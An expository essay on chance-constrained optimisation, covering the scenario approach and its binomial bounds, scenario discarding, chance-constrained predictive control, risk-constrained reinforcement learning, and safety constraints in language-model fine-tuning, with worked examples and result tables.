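Suppose an engineer wants to minimise a linear cost cᵀx while satisfying g(x, ξ) ≤ 0 for most values of ξ, where g is convex in x. The scenario approach is to draw N values of ξ independently and solve

minimise cᵀx subject to g(x, ξ₁) ≤ 0, …, g(x, ξ_N) ≤ 0

This is an ordinary convex problem with N constraints. The function g can depend on ξ in any way, and the engineer only needs to be able to sample from the distribution. Because the problem leaves out most of the possible constraints, the objective value at its solution x_N is never higher than that of the worst-case design.

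The draw determines x_N, so the violation probability V(x_N) is itself random. The guarantee therefore involves two probabilities:

P( V(x_N) > ε ) ≤ β

With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the engineer accepts a design that may fail for up to one plant in a hundred. There is also a chance of at most one in ten billion that the true failure rate is higher because the sample was unrepresentative (in the extreme case, the same plant drawn N times). The first risk applies to every plant the factory builds, while the second arises only once, when the engineer draws the sample.

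### Why a few scenarios determine the design

A support constraint is a sampled constraint whose removal would change the solution. When minimising a single gain x that must be at least ξ, only the largest sampled ξ gives a support constraint. A convex problem with n decision variables and a unique solution has at most n support constraints.

The reason is Helly's theorem, a result in geometry. If a finite collection of convex sets in n dimensions has no point common to all of them, then some n + 1 of those sets have no common point. The theorem applies here to the N sets of decisions that the scenarios allow, together with the set of all decisions with a better objective value than x_N. These N + 1 sets have no common point, because x_N is the best decision that satisfies every scenario. Some n + 1 of them therefore have no common point, and the set of better decisions must be one of these,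 since x_N lies in all the others. The remaining n sets come from scenarios, and no decision that satisfies those n scenarios is better than x_N. Imposing them alone would give the same solution, so the engineer could delete any of the other scenarios without changing it.

Without convexity, the limit on the number of support constraints fails, even for a single variable. Suppose each scenario forbids a short interval, and the sampled intervals form a chain from zero upwards in which each overlaps only its neighbours. The smallest permitted x lies at the end of the chain, and removing any interval opens an earlier gap, so every scenario is a support constraint. *Beyond Chance-Constrained Convex Mixed-Integer Optimization* (De Loera, La Haye and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to some problems with whole-number variables. The limit can be much larger for these problems, because the version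 of Helly's theorem for n whole-number variables replaces n + 1 with 2ⁿ. Garatti and Campi call convexity a restrictive assumption, but point out that engineers can rewrite many control problems in convex form.

The limit on support constraints leads directly to a limit on the average violation. Draw N + 1 scenarios, set one aside at random, and optimise over the rest. The design can violate the scenario set aside only if that scenario is a support constraint of the problem with all N + 1. At most n of them are, and each is equally likely to be the one set aside, so

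E[ V(x_N) ] ≤ n/(N + 1)

*On the expected probability of constraint violation in sampled convex programs* (2009) derives an exact expression for this average by a similar counting argument. But an average alone gives a weak guarantee. By Markov's inequality, the probability that V(x_N) exceeds ε is at most its average divided by ε, so a confidence parameter of β would require about n/(εβ) scenarios, or two million for n = 200 and ε = β = 0.01.

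### The binomial bound

In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, replaced such estimates with a formula that nobody can improve for convex problems in general:

P( V(x_N) > ε ) ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{n−1} C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^{N−i}

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios from N. The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than n failures in N independent trials that each fail with probability ε. The two sides are equal for fully supported problems, which have exactly n support constraints with probability 1.

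The proof is short when the design is a single number x and the aim is to minimise it. The constraint for each scenario ξ is convex, so the values of x that satisfy it form an interval, which starts at some value a(ξ). The solution x_N is the largest of the sampled values a(ξᵢ). It cannot lie above the interval of a new scenario, because the theorem assumes that every finite set of scenarios has a feasible design. It therefore violates the new constraint only if the new a(ξ) is above x_N.

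V(x_N) therefore exceeds ε only if all N sampled values fall below the value at risk of a(ξ) at level 1 − ε. The argument from the 1990s for a controller chosen before sampling then gives

P( V(x_N) > ε ) ≤ (1 − ε)^N

This is the formula for n = 1, and the two sides are equal if a(ξ) has a continuous distribution. With a single variable, optimising on the sample requires no more plants than testing a fixed design.

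For larger n, Campi and Garatti count the possible groups of support constraints. In a fully supported problem, each group of n scenarios is equally likely to be the one that determines the solution, so a given group does so with probability 1/C(N, n). This happens exactly when the other N − n scenarios all satisfy the design determined by the group. If that design has violation probability v, they do so with probability (1 − v)^{N−n}. The average of (1 − v)^{N−n} must therefore be 1/C(N, n) for every N from n upwards, and only one distribution has all these averages, namely P(v ≤ α) = αⁿ. Adding up over the groups gives

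P( V(x_N) > ε ) = C(N, n) ∫ from ε to 1 of (1 − v)^{N−n} · n v^{n−1} dv

and repeated integration by parts turns the integral into the binomial sum. When a problem has fewer support constraints, Campi and Garatti enlarge the solution to a ball that touches n constraints. The ball violates constraints at least as often as its centre does, so the formula is still an upper bound.

They illustrate the difference with 1,650 random points in the plane. Finding the strip around a straight line that contains all the points and has the smallest vertical width is a fully supported problem with three variables. The probability that this strip misses more than 1% of the underlying distribution is exactly the binomial sum, about 10⁻⁵. For the smallest disc that contains all the points, 10⁻⁵ is only an upper limit, because two points at opposite ends of a diameter can alone determine the disc. The previous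 bound on the same probability was 48.4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

### How many scenarios?

In 2006 Nemirovski and Shapiro objected that the scenario approach was hard to apply even to medium-sized problems. They used the bound then available,

N ≥ (2n/ε) ln(12/ε) + (2/ε) ln(2/β) + 2n

which gives 285,063 scenarios for 200 variables with ε = β = 0.01. The binomial formula later led to a simpler explicit bound, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + n), and solving the formula numerically gives a smaller sample still.

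| Rule | Scenarios for n = 200, ε = β = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Average violation with Markov's inequality | 1,999,999 |
| Explicit bound quoted in 2006 | 285,063 |
| Later explicit bound | 40,922 |
| Binomial formula, solved numerically | about 23,420 |

Better analysis removed more than nine tenths of the sample that Nemirovski and Shapiro had calculated, but their objection still applies. In a fully supported problem the average violation is exactly n/(N + 1), so no analysis could bring N much below n/ε, which is 20,000 here. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises the binomial figure to about 234,000, and reducing it to one in a million raises the figure to about 234 million. The Bernstein approximation stays the same size however small ε is, and Nemirovski and Shapiro report that it compared favourably with the scenario approach in their experiments. They also mention a modified scenario method in which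 N grows only very slowly as ε shrinks, but it requires constraints that are linear in ξ and a convenient distribution, such as a normal one, so it is much less general than the original.

As with a fixed controller, the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of uncertain parameters, and it grows slowly as the required confidence rises. With ε still at 0.01, reducing β from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁰ raises the number given by the binomial bound only from 23,420 to about 30,300.

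### A compensator for an uncertain plant

Campi and colleagues work through a small control problem in which the output y of a plant responds to a control signal u and a random disturbance w:

y_{t+1} = a·y_t + b·u_t + c₁·w_t + c₂·w_{t−1}

The disturbances are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the engineer can measure them. A compensator uses the two latest measurements to set u_t = k₁w_t + k₂w_{t−1}, and the aim is to keep the long-run variance of y small. Writing p = c₁ + bk₁ and q = c₂ + bk₂, this variance is

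(p² + q² + 2apq)/(1 − a²)

If the engineer knew the plant exactly, setting k₁ = −c₁/b and k₂ = −c₂/b would cancel the disturbance. For the nominal plant, with a = 0.45, b = 1, c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.5, these gains are k₁ = −0.2 and k₂ = −0.5. But in the example all four coefficients depend on two unknown numbers, each between −1/3 and 1/3, through squares, sines and an exponential. Even a small departure from the nominal plant can raise a to almost 0.95, which makes the effects of each disturbance last much longer.

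This complicated dependence makes worst-case design awkward but does not affect the scenario approach. For any one plant, the variance is a convex quadratic function of k₁ and k₂. The engineer adds a third variable h, so n = 3, and minimises it while keeping the variance at or below h for every sampled plant. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the binomial formula gives 2,901 plants and the explicit bound gives 5,206. Campi and colleagues used the smaller number in a 2008 conference version and the larger one in 2009. They drew both samples uniformly over the two unknown numbers, and both gave k₁ = −0.50, k₂ = −0.53 and h = 1.16.

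Their comparison is with the nominal compensator, but with only two unknown numbers we can also search for the exact worst case.

| Compensator | Variance for the nominal plant | Largest variance for any plant |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal (−0.2, −0.5) | 0 | about 5.1 |
| Sampled (−0.50, −0.53) | 0.12 | about 1.21 |
| Exact worst-case (−0.502, −0.532) | 0.13 | about 1.19 |

The sampled compensator is almost identical to the worst-case one. Its variance exceeds the guaranteed 1.16 for roughly 0.2% of plants, well within the permitted 1%, and never by much. Thousands of draws cover a square densely, so they miss little of it. Sampling mainly makes the computation easier here, since accepting some failures improves the guaranteed variance by only 2% or 3%. With dozens of parameters, a sample would leave much more of the range unexplored, and the two designs could differ considerably.

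The violations in this example are small, but the theorem does not limit their size. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* derives an upper bound on the largest possible violation and relates it to the violation probability.

The 1% guarantee also applies only to plants drawn uniformly over the square. If all of a factory's plants fell in the small regions of the square where the variance exceeds 1.16, every one would break the limit. Dividing ε by a factor k, the remedy for ambiguous chance constraints, also works here but requires about k times as many scenarios.

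Prandini, Campi and Garatti, in *Controller Design through Random Sampling*, had to invent a distribution for a problem with a known plant and an unknown disturbance. The disturbance stays constant between occasional jumps, and they specified how often it jumps and how large it can be. Each scenario is a complete disturbance history of 300 time steps. The controller must keep the output small and keep the control signal within a limit at every step. All these conditions count as one scenario, so the guarantee is a joint chance constraint, and adding time steps does not increase N. With ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, they used 1,370 histories. The guaranteed cost, a sum of squared outputs, was 9.46 when the control signal could reach 10 and 27.49 when it could reach only 1. (The binomial formula gives 570 histories for the same n, ε and β.)

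### Dropping scenarios to improve performance

A very small β makes the typical design much safer than ε requires. With three variables and 2,901 plants, the average violation probability is at most 3/2,902, or about 0.1%, although the engineer would accept 1%. This extra safety may reduce performance. Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, recover some of that performance by drawing a larger sample and then deleting k scenarios.

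They demonstrate the effect with a one-variable problem. The aim is to find the smallest x that exceeds ξ, a random number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, with probability at least 80%. The ideal answer is 0.8. With 15 scenarios and none deleted, the average solution is 0.94. With 552 scenarios and the 93 largest deleted, it is 0.83. In both cases the probability of violating the chance constraint is about 3.5%, so the larger sample gives a better design at the same level of confidence.

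Their theorem covers any rule for choosing which scenarios to delete, provided that the final design violates all of them:

P( V > ε ) ≤ C(k + n − 1, k) · Σ_{i=0}^{k+n−1} C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^{N−i}

To prove it, they first fix the k scenarios to delete. The other N − k determine a design, and the 2008 theorem limits how often its violation probability v is large. The design violates all k deleted scenarios with probability vᵏ. Together, these facts bound the probability of a bad outcome for that choice of scenarios, and adding the bounds for all C(N, k) choices gives the theorem. Because the sum covers every choice, the engineer can look at the sample before deciding what to delete.

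In their larger example, they fit a cubic curve to 2,000 data points and look for the narrowest strip around the curve that contains the points. They use the strip to predict where new points will fall. The table shows how the strip's width and the guarantee change as they delete points, with β = 10⁻¹⁰ in every row.

| Points deleted | Share of sample | Strip width | Limit on probability that a new point falls outside |
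|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.08 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.32 | 3.1% |
| 30 | 1.5% | 3.46 | 5.1% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 2.84 | 6.8% |
| 90 | 4.5% | 2.06 | 9.7% |

Deleting ten points narrows the strip by 29%. The user can compare all the rows before choosing one, because the probability that any of the guarantees is wrong is at most the sum of their β values. The data points are the scenarios, so the user doesn't have to know or invent a distribution, but does have to assume that the points are independent and that new ones will come from the same source.

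Finding the best k scenarios to delete is a hard combinatorial problem, like choosing which scenarios to ignore in a chance constraint over a finite list. Campi and Garatti (2010) use a greedy procedure instead in *Variable Robustness Control*. It tries removing each scenario that currently limits the design, deletes the one whose removal improves the objective most, and repeats. The guarantee on violations still holds, but the design's objective value may be worse than necessary. The 2011 paper proves that this value comes close to the true chance-constrained optimum if the deletion is optimal, but acknowledges that optimal deletion can be impractical. *Uncertainty Partitioning with Probabilistic Feasibility and Performance Guarantees for Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) still lists the lack of explicit performance bounds as a gap in the method.

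Garatti and Campi explain why a simpler way to trade safety for performance, shrinking the whole range of uncertainty and designing for the worst case in what remains, usually works badly. In a box with ten parameters, reducing each range by 30% leaves only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the original volume. The cases that most limit performance often lie in a long, thin region, like the icicles that Lagoa and Barmish described. Deleting scenarios can remove such a region while keeping nearly all the rest of the box.

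### Solving a smaller problem more than once

Some convex problems become too slow to solve with thousands of constraints, especially when each constraint involves a large matrix. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* reduces the number by allowing for failed attempts. The engineer solves the problem with fewer scenarios, tests the design on a fresh random sample, and starts again with new scenarios if it fails. Testing a design on many plants is usually much easier than optimising over them, and several computers can share the work.

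For the compensator with ε = 0.01, 310 plants give each attempt at least a 60% chance of success, while near certainty in one attempt requires 2,901. With a perfect test, the engineer would need at most 1.7 attempts on average, and the chance of needing more than 23 is below one in a billion. The saving is smaller in problems with many variables. With n = 200 and ε = 0.01, a 60% chance of success still requires about 20,300 scenarios, compared with 30,300 for β = 10⁻¹⁰. Reducing the number of scenarios, N, much further would make almost every attempt fail, because N would fall below n/ε.

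A real test is also random and may approve a bad design. Requiring no failures in 2,292 test plants would limit the chance of approving any given bad design to 10⁻¹⁰, but an acceptable design that fails for 0.5% of plants would pass only about once in 100,000 attempts. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* therefore uses a larger test sample and accepts the design if the share of failures is below a level somewhat smaller than ε. Cannon (2017) also combines repeated optimisation with a count of violations on additional samples, and derives tighter confidence bounds than those for greedy or optimal deletion. The test stage does not require convexity, because the design is fixed before testing begins.

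## 1999 to 2026: limits on failure probability in predictive control and reinforcement learning

Model predictive control solves a new optimisation problem at every time step, whereas a controller designed from scenarios usually keeps the same settings for as long as the plant runs. At each step, the predictive controller measures the current state, plans its inputs for several steps ahead and applies only the first. Disturbances make the predicted states uncertain, so an engineer can put chance constraints on those states.

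### Tightening the limit

For a linear system with normal disturbances, the chance constraint has a simple deterministic equivalent. Let s be the state, u the input and ξ the disturbance, with

s_{t+1} = A·s_t + B·u_t + ξ_t

where the disturbances are independent with mean zero and covariance Σ. The limit is cᵀs ≤ b. The predicted mean s̄ᵢ, i steps ahead, follows the same equation without the disturbance. The predicted covariance starts at zero and grows according to Σᵢ = A·Σᵢ₋₁·Aᵀ + Σ. Since cᵀs is normal at every step, the argument from 1963 gives

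cᵀs̄ᵢ ≤ b − Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)·√(cᵀΣᵢc)

The safety margin on the right does not depend on the inputs, so the engineer can calculate it in advance and the constraint remains linear.

Suppose a tank overflows above 100 cm and the level is now 90 cm. Each hour, the level changes by the amount a pump adds or removes, plus a disturbance with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The operator wants the tank as full as possible, with at most a 5% chance of overflow at each step. The predicted standard deviation is 2 cm after one hour, 2.83 cm after two and 3.46 cm after three, so the mean level can be at most 96.7, 95.3 and 94.3 cm. The plan is therefore to add 6.7 cm in the first hour, then remove 1.4 cm in the second and 1.0 cm in the third.

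The controller carries out only the first planned move. If the disturbance raises the level to 97.7 cm, the next plan again allows a mean of 96.7 cm one hour ahead, so the pump removes 1.0 cm. The original plan's target for that time was 95.3 cm because it had to account for two hours of disturbances.

In *Chance-constrained model predictive control*, Schwarm and Nikolaou (1999) treated a harder case, in which the model's coefficients are uncertain. These coefficients multiply the inputs, so the margin grows with the size of the control moves, as it did for the refinery's uncertain processing times. Schwarm and Nikolaou took the general form of the problem from a textbook in the older field of stochastic programming.

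Schwarm and Nikolaou tested the method on a simulated distillation column, using models estimated from 200, 500 or 1,000 noisy measurements. The controller had to change the temperature at the top of the column while keeping the bottom temperature above a limit. Ordinary predictive control often broke the limit by a wide margin, while a chance constraint at 99% prevented violations. They also tried tightening the limit by a fixed amount. With the 200-measurement model, this failed even when they moved the limit to the target temperature.

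### Dividing the risk over a trajectory

A 5% limit at each of 20 steps allows a 64% chance of at least one failure if the failures are independent, so a drone that must not crash needs a joint chance constraint on its whole trajectory. The usual approach is to divide ε among the steps, as the supplier did with two products. (The inequality behind this is called the union bound.)

An equal split is simplest, but it often requires larger margins than necessary at the steps where space is tight. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a predicted standard deviation of 2 cm, and the total allowed failure probability is 5%. An equal split allows 0.5% per step and requires a margin of 5.2 cm at every step. If the plan comes close to a constraint at only one step, the engineer can give that step 4.9% and divide the remaining 0.1% among the other nine. The margin at the critical step falls to 3.3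 cm. The margin at the other steps rises to 7.4 cm, which does not change the plan if they already have that much room.

Choosing the split to improve performance is called risk allocation. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), Ono, Williams and Blackmore illustrate it with a racing car that must reach its goal quickly with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. The driver should take more risk where a smaller safety margin saves a lot of time, and less where it saves little.

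*Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) credits the idea to Ono and Williams and describes their iterative algorithm. The algorithm starts with a plan that satisfies each step's risk limit, moves unused risk to the steps where the limit restricts the plan, and solves the problem again. It cannot start if no plan satisfies the initial limits. The 2018 paper's variant moves unused risk to steps that violate their limits, which can help to find a first plan.

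*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares an equal split of risk with iterative allocation on a trajectory with a total risk limit of 3%. The true risk was far below the limit with the equal split, and very close to it with iterative allocation.

An optimiser can also choose the plan and the split together. For the tank, Φ⁻¹(1 − εᵢ) is a convex function of εᵢ when εᵢ is below 1/2, so the combined problem is convex. According to *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021), its own problem is not convex because the risk variables multiply the decision variables. For avoiding obstacles, the paper offers an improvement that takes less computation. A vehicle is clear of a four-sided obstacle if it stays beyond any one side, so the constraints for the other three sides need no share of the risk.

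### Which probability matters after replanning?

Scenarios can replace the normal distribution in predictive control, as in any convex problem. At each time step, the controller draws N possible sequences of disturbances and finds inputs that keep the state within its limits for all of them. Early versions used the scenario bound to limit the whole plan's probability of failure with high confidence, even though the controller discarded most of that plan at the next step.

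Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013), in *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, based the guarantee on the first step alone. They also replaced high confidence at every step with a limit on the average share of time steps that violate the constraint. If r is the largest number of support constraints that the first step can contribute, the average violation probability is at most

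r/(N + 1)

This is the earlier bound n/(N + 1) with r in place of n, the number of decision variables. A longer plan has more variables, but r never exceeds the number of inputs at a single step.

Their example had two inputs and a five-step plan, with violations allowed on 10% of steps. The formula gives N = 19 scenarios, since 2/20 is 10%. Over 10,000 simulated steps, the state broke its limits 9.87% of the time. Earlier methods needed about 400 scenarios and produced violations on only about 0.05% of steps, which made the controller more cautious than the 10% limit required and worsened its performance. Drawing 1,295 scenarios and discarding 100 reduced the average cost only slightly, from 3.78 to 3.72, but made the cost less variable.

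The guarantee is weaker than the older one. With 19 scenarios and two support constraints, the binomial formula allows the violation probability to exceed 10% on up to 42% of steps. This matters little for the uses Schildbach and colleagues suggest, such as room temperatures or fatigue in wind turbine blades, where harm depends on how often violations occur. It would be the wrong guarantee for a drone, because a single violation could cause a crash. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) still chooses the number of scenarios, N, to achieve a stated confidence 1 − β.

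### A feasible plan today and none tomorrow

A controller that replans must find a feasible plan every time. A method is recursively feasible if a feasible plan at one step guarantees that there will be one at the next. Chance constraints make this difficult because a plan can satisfy them without accounting for every unlikely disturbance, and one of those disturbances can still occur and leave the controller with no feasible plan.

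Suppose the tank's pump can remove at most 2 cm an hour. The plan above meets every limit and never removes more than 1.4 cm in an hour. After the first hour the mean level is 96.7 cm, and the next plan must bring the mean down to 96.7 cm or lower. The pump cannot do this if the actual level is above 98.7 cm, which happens whenever the disturbance exceeds one standard deviation. A plan with a 5% chance of overflow therefore has a 16% chance of leaving no feasible plan an hour later. At 99 cm, for example, the tank has not overflowed, but the chance of overflow in the next hour is 6.7% even with the pump at full power.

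Charnes and colleagues had distinguished between a limit on the total probability of failure and a limit that must hold again after each observation. Predictive control normally uses the second kind, so the controller cannot take more risk in the second hour because of bad luck in the first.

One remedy is a soft constraint, which lets the controller exceed the limit at a high penalty. Schwarm and Nikolaou used this when the limits were too tight to satisfy. The controller can then always find an input, but the stated probability no longer holds. If disturbances are bounded, the engineer can instead require the first step to leave a feasible next plan for every possible disturbance, which brings back worst-case design for that step. This cannot work for the tank, because a normally distributed disturbance can always exceed the pump's capacity. Schildbach and colleagues assume that a feasible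 plan always exists, which they acknowledge is restrictive in theory but consider reasonable for many applications.

### Learning a policy by trial

Predictive control needs a model of the system. In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, by trying actions and observing the costs or rewards. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, put limits on the tail of the cost distribution into this setting. Let θ be the policy's parameters, C the total cost of a run and D the total of a second cost, such as damage. Their chance-constrained problem is

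minimise E[C] subject to P(D ≥ b) ≤ ε

and their other problem replaces the constraint with CVaR(D; 1 − ε) ≤ b, a limit on the average of the worst ε share of outcomes.

They turn the constraint into a price. For the chance constraint, the Lagrangian is

L(θ, λ) = E[C] + λ·( P(D ≥ b) − ε ), with λ ≥ 0

The algorithm adjusts θ to reduce L and λ to increase it. If more than a share ε of the simulated runs fail, λ rises, which penalises failure more heavily. If fewer fail, λ falls. λ resembles the penalty per missing unit in a recourse model, except that the user sets ε and the algorithm searches for the penalty.

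Reducing L requires the gradient of a probability. A single run either fails or does not, so its outcome has no useful gradient, but the probability of each run changes smoothly with the policy. If p_θ is the probability of a run under the policy, then

∇P(D ≥ b) = E[ 1{D ≥ b} · ∇ log p_θ ]

where 1{D ≥ b} is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. The environment's own probabilities do not depend on θ and drop out of ∇ log p_θ, so the algorithm can estimate the gradient from sampled runs without a model. Chow and colleagues update λ much more slowly than θ and prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy.

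The test problem has a buyer with up to 20 periods to make a purchase. The price starts at 1, and each period it doubles with probability 65% and otherwise halves, while waiting costs 0.1 per period. The limit was 3 at the 95% level, and each learned policy was simulated 10,000 times. The actor-critic methods in the table also learn to predict future costs, and their constrained versions take account of the cost so far.

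| Method | Mean cost | 95% quantile | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no limit | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient, chance constraint | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint (one of two versions) | 1.326 | 1.283 | 2.145 |

The chance constraint halved the 95% quantile under the policy gradient method but raised the mean cost by 69%. Most of that increase was unnecessary, because the policy in the last row meets the same limit at a mean cost of 1.326. Chow and colleagues blame local optima for solutions that are safer than required. In the fourth row, the quantile is within the limit but the worst 5% of purchases cost 4 on average, which is a familiar weakness of chance constraints.

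### Why a limit on the average is not enough

Most work on safe reinforcement learning limits the expected total damage in a run rather than the probability of failure. This is easier to optimise, but it controls the probability of failure only loosely. Suppose a run fails when its damage exceeds 10, and the policy must keep average damage at or below 1. A policy can meet this limit and still fail in 9.5% of runs, by causing damage of 10.5 in those runs and none in the rest. Markov's inequality guarantees only that at most 10% of runs fail. Using it to guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% would require average damage of at most 0.1, which would rule out a policy that causes damage of 1 in every run and never fails.

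If the cost is the number of unsafe steps, keeping its expected total at or below ε ensures that the probability of any unsafe step is at most ε. But this limit can be far too strict. A policy that fails in 1% of runs and then stays unsafe for 50 steps has an expected total of 0.5, so a limit of ε = 0.01 would rule it out even though its failure probability is 0.01. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note more generally, in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that a limit on expected cost can imply a limit on probability but is not equivalent to one.

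A guarantee that holds "with high probability" can still limit only the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees with high probability that every policy used during learning meets its limit on expected cost. That probability is like β because it concerns randomness in the learning process. According to the paper, individual runs may still exceed the limit.

### Recent guarantees for learned policies

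Putting the limit on the probability itself makes learning harder, because the best action can depend on how much damage has already occurred. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, add the remaining damage budget to the state, after which they can calculate the failure probability one step at a time. If H is the effective length of a run, the number of samples they need grows roughly as

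(number of states) × (number of actions) × ( H³/e² + H/m² )

where e is the permitted loss of reward and m is a safety margin in the failure probability. They prove that no method can do much better in general. The first term is the usual cost of learning a good policy, so the chance constraint need not require much more data. The computation remains difficult, and the theorem assumes that a suitable planning algorithm is available.

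Mestres and colleagues require a robot to stay in a safe set throughout a run with probability at least 1 − ε. Their algorithm follows the ordinary learning direction as closely as it can while limiting any increase in constraint violation. They prove that, with high probability, constraint violation during training stays below a bound that depends on sampling error and on bias in the estimates. They trained policies in simulation and then ran them, without further training, on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone.

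As they acknowledge, the theorem does not cover those experiments because the practical version does not meet all the theorem's assumptions. One obstacle is the number of runs required. Their formula gives about 40 billion runs per update for a policy with 100,000 parameters, gradient estimates bounded by 1, a tolerance of 0.01 and a 0.1% chance of error.

### Fine-tuning language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the language model learns to produce responses that score well under a learned model of human preferences. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a limit on expected harm, measured by a second learned model. They train a candidate language model on part of the data, test it on the rest, and release it only if an upper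 confidence bound on its average harm is within the limit.

With β = 0.1, none of 30 trials returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But the limit applies to average harm, so very harmless responses can offset harmful ones. The harm model is also trained only on comparisons between responses, which do not determine which score means zero harm.

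Another approach is to improve the average score of the worst responses, which is a CVaR objective. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) identifies wasted samples as the main difficulty, since a simple method that trains on the worst 1% of responses must discard the other 99%.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a new task, can weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) use a chance constraint to limit this. They measure how much the model's loss on each of 5,000 safe example responses rises from its value before fine-tuning, and allow the rise to exceed 0.1 for at most 5% of the examples. A rise of 0.1 means that the model has become about 10% less likely to give the safe response. They draw explicitly on the older theory, citing Charnes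 and Cooper, Calafiore and Campi, and Chow and colleagues.

To make the constraint differentiable, the method replaces the count of failures with the ramp max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0), where Δ is the rise in loss. This ramp is Nemirovski and Shapiro's tightest generating function with a fixed scale. At these settings it simplifies to max(10Δ, 0), so the method requires the average of max(Δ, 0) to be at most 0.005. This still limits an average, but improvements on some examples can no longer cancel deterioration on others, and it implies the chance constraint. At each training step, the method changes the ordinary update only as much as the constraint requires. It estimates the constraint from small batches, so the guarantee is approximate in practice.

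In the main test, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. The table gives average results over three runs for Qwen 3.5 4B, one of three models tested. A classifier scores the responses to 700 harmful prompts, and those with a harm score above 0.4 count as harmful. SafeGrad is a rival method that removes conflicts between the task and safety gradients.

| Training | Harmful responses after sentiment task | Sentiment accuracy | Harmful responses after maths task | Maths accuracy |
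|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 96.7% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Chance-constrained | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The constraint kept the rate of harmful responses near its original level, but it reduced performance slightly on the sentiment task and substantially in maths. None of the seven rival defences in the main comparison combines the same update with a limit on ordinary average loss, so the results do not show how much the form of the constraint contributed. The method also preserves only the safety that the original model had. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 78.6% of the prompts before fine-tuning and to between 77.6% and 79.4% afterwards. The current version only measures how likely the model is to give a fixed set of safe responses, so Entesari and Fazlyab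 suggest applying the constraint to the model's own responses in future.

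## 2018 to 2026: sample-based guarantees for learned models

Campi and Garatti had already used observations as scenarios in fitting a strip around 2,000 data points, whereas control engineers had usually simulated random plants to generate scenarios. Using observations this way turns the scenario approach into a theory of learning. Each training example is a scenario, the trained model is the design, and a wrong prediction is a violated constraint, so the violation probability is the model's error rate on new data.

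A researcher with a fixed dataset cannot choose the number of scenarios, N, as an engineer with a simulator can. Campi, Carè and Garatti observe in *Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach* that many control scientists still regard the theory as a way to choose a sample size, although it has moved well beyond that. Researchers now ask how often a model trained on the data they already have will fail.

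The binomial bound is poorly suited to this question because it gives no useful limit when n, the number of decision variables, exceeds N, the number of samples. A neural network may have a million adjustable parameters but only a thousand training examples.

### Solve first, then count

Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, replaced n with a number that the user observes after solving the problem. (The journal printed the paper in 2018.) The user finds the solution x_N, counts its support constraints, meaning those whose removal would change it, and reads the bound from the count. If there are k of them, the bound ε(k) is the value of ε between 0 and 1 that solves

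C(N, k)(1 − ε)^{N−k} = β/(N + 1) · Σ_{m=k}^{N} C(m, k)(1 − ε)^{m−k}

and the guarantee is

P( V(x_N) > ε(k) ) ≤ β

Multiplying both sides of the equation by ε^{k+1} shows that, when β is small, ε(k) is very nearly the failure rate ε at which (N + 1)ε times the probability of exactly k failures in N trials equals β.

In their example, Campi and Garatti drew 1,000 points from a normal distribution in 100 dimensions and found the smallest ball containing all of them. The ball has 101 variables, 100 for its centre and one for its radius. With β = 10⁻⁶, the binomial formula limits the probability that a new point falls outside the ball to 15.17%, whatever the sample looks like. Only 28 points determined the ball in their run, which gives a bound of ε(28) = 6.71%. Because they knew the distribution, they could calculate the true probability, which was 3.67%. They repeated the experiment 500 times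 and found between 20 and 43 support constraints, which correspond to bounds from 5.5% to 8.8%. The true probability was below the bound every time.

Campi and Garatti show that 28 cannot simply replace n in the binomial formula, because a problem with 101 variables that happens to have 28 support constraints is different from one that could never have more than 28. The substitution would give 5.97%, about 0.7 percentage points below the valid bound. With 101 support constraints, the new bound is 16.3%, slightly worse than the old bound of 15.17%. No method could improve on 15.17% for every possible count, because the binomial formula is exact for fully supported problems.

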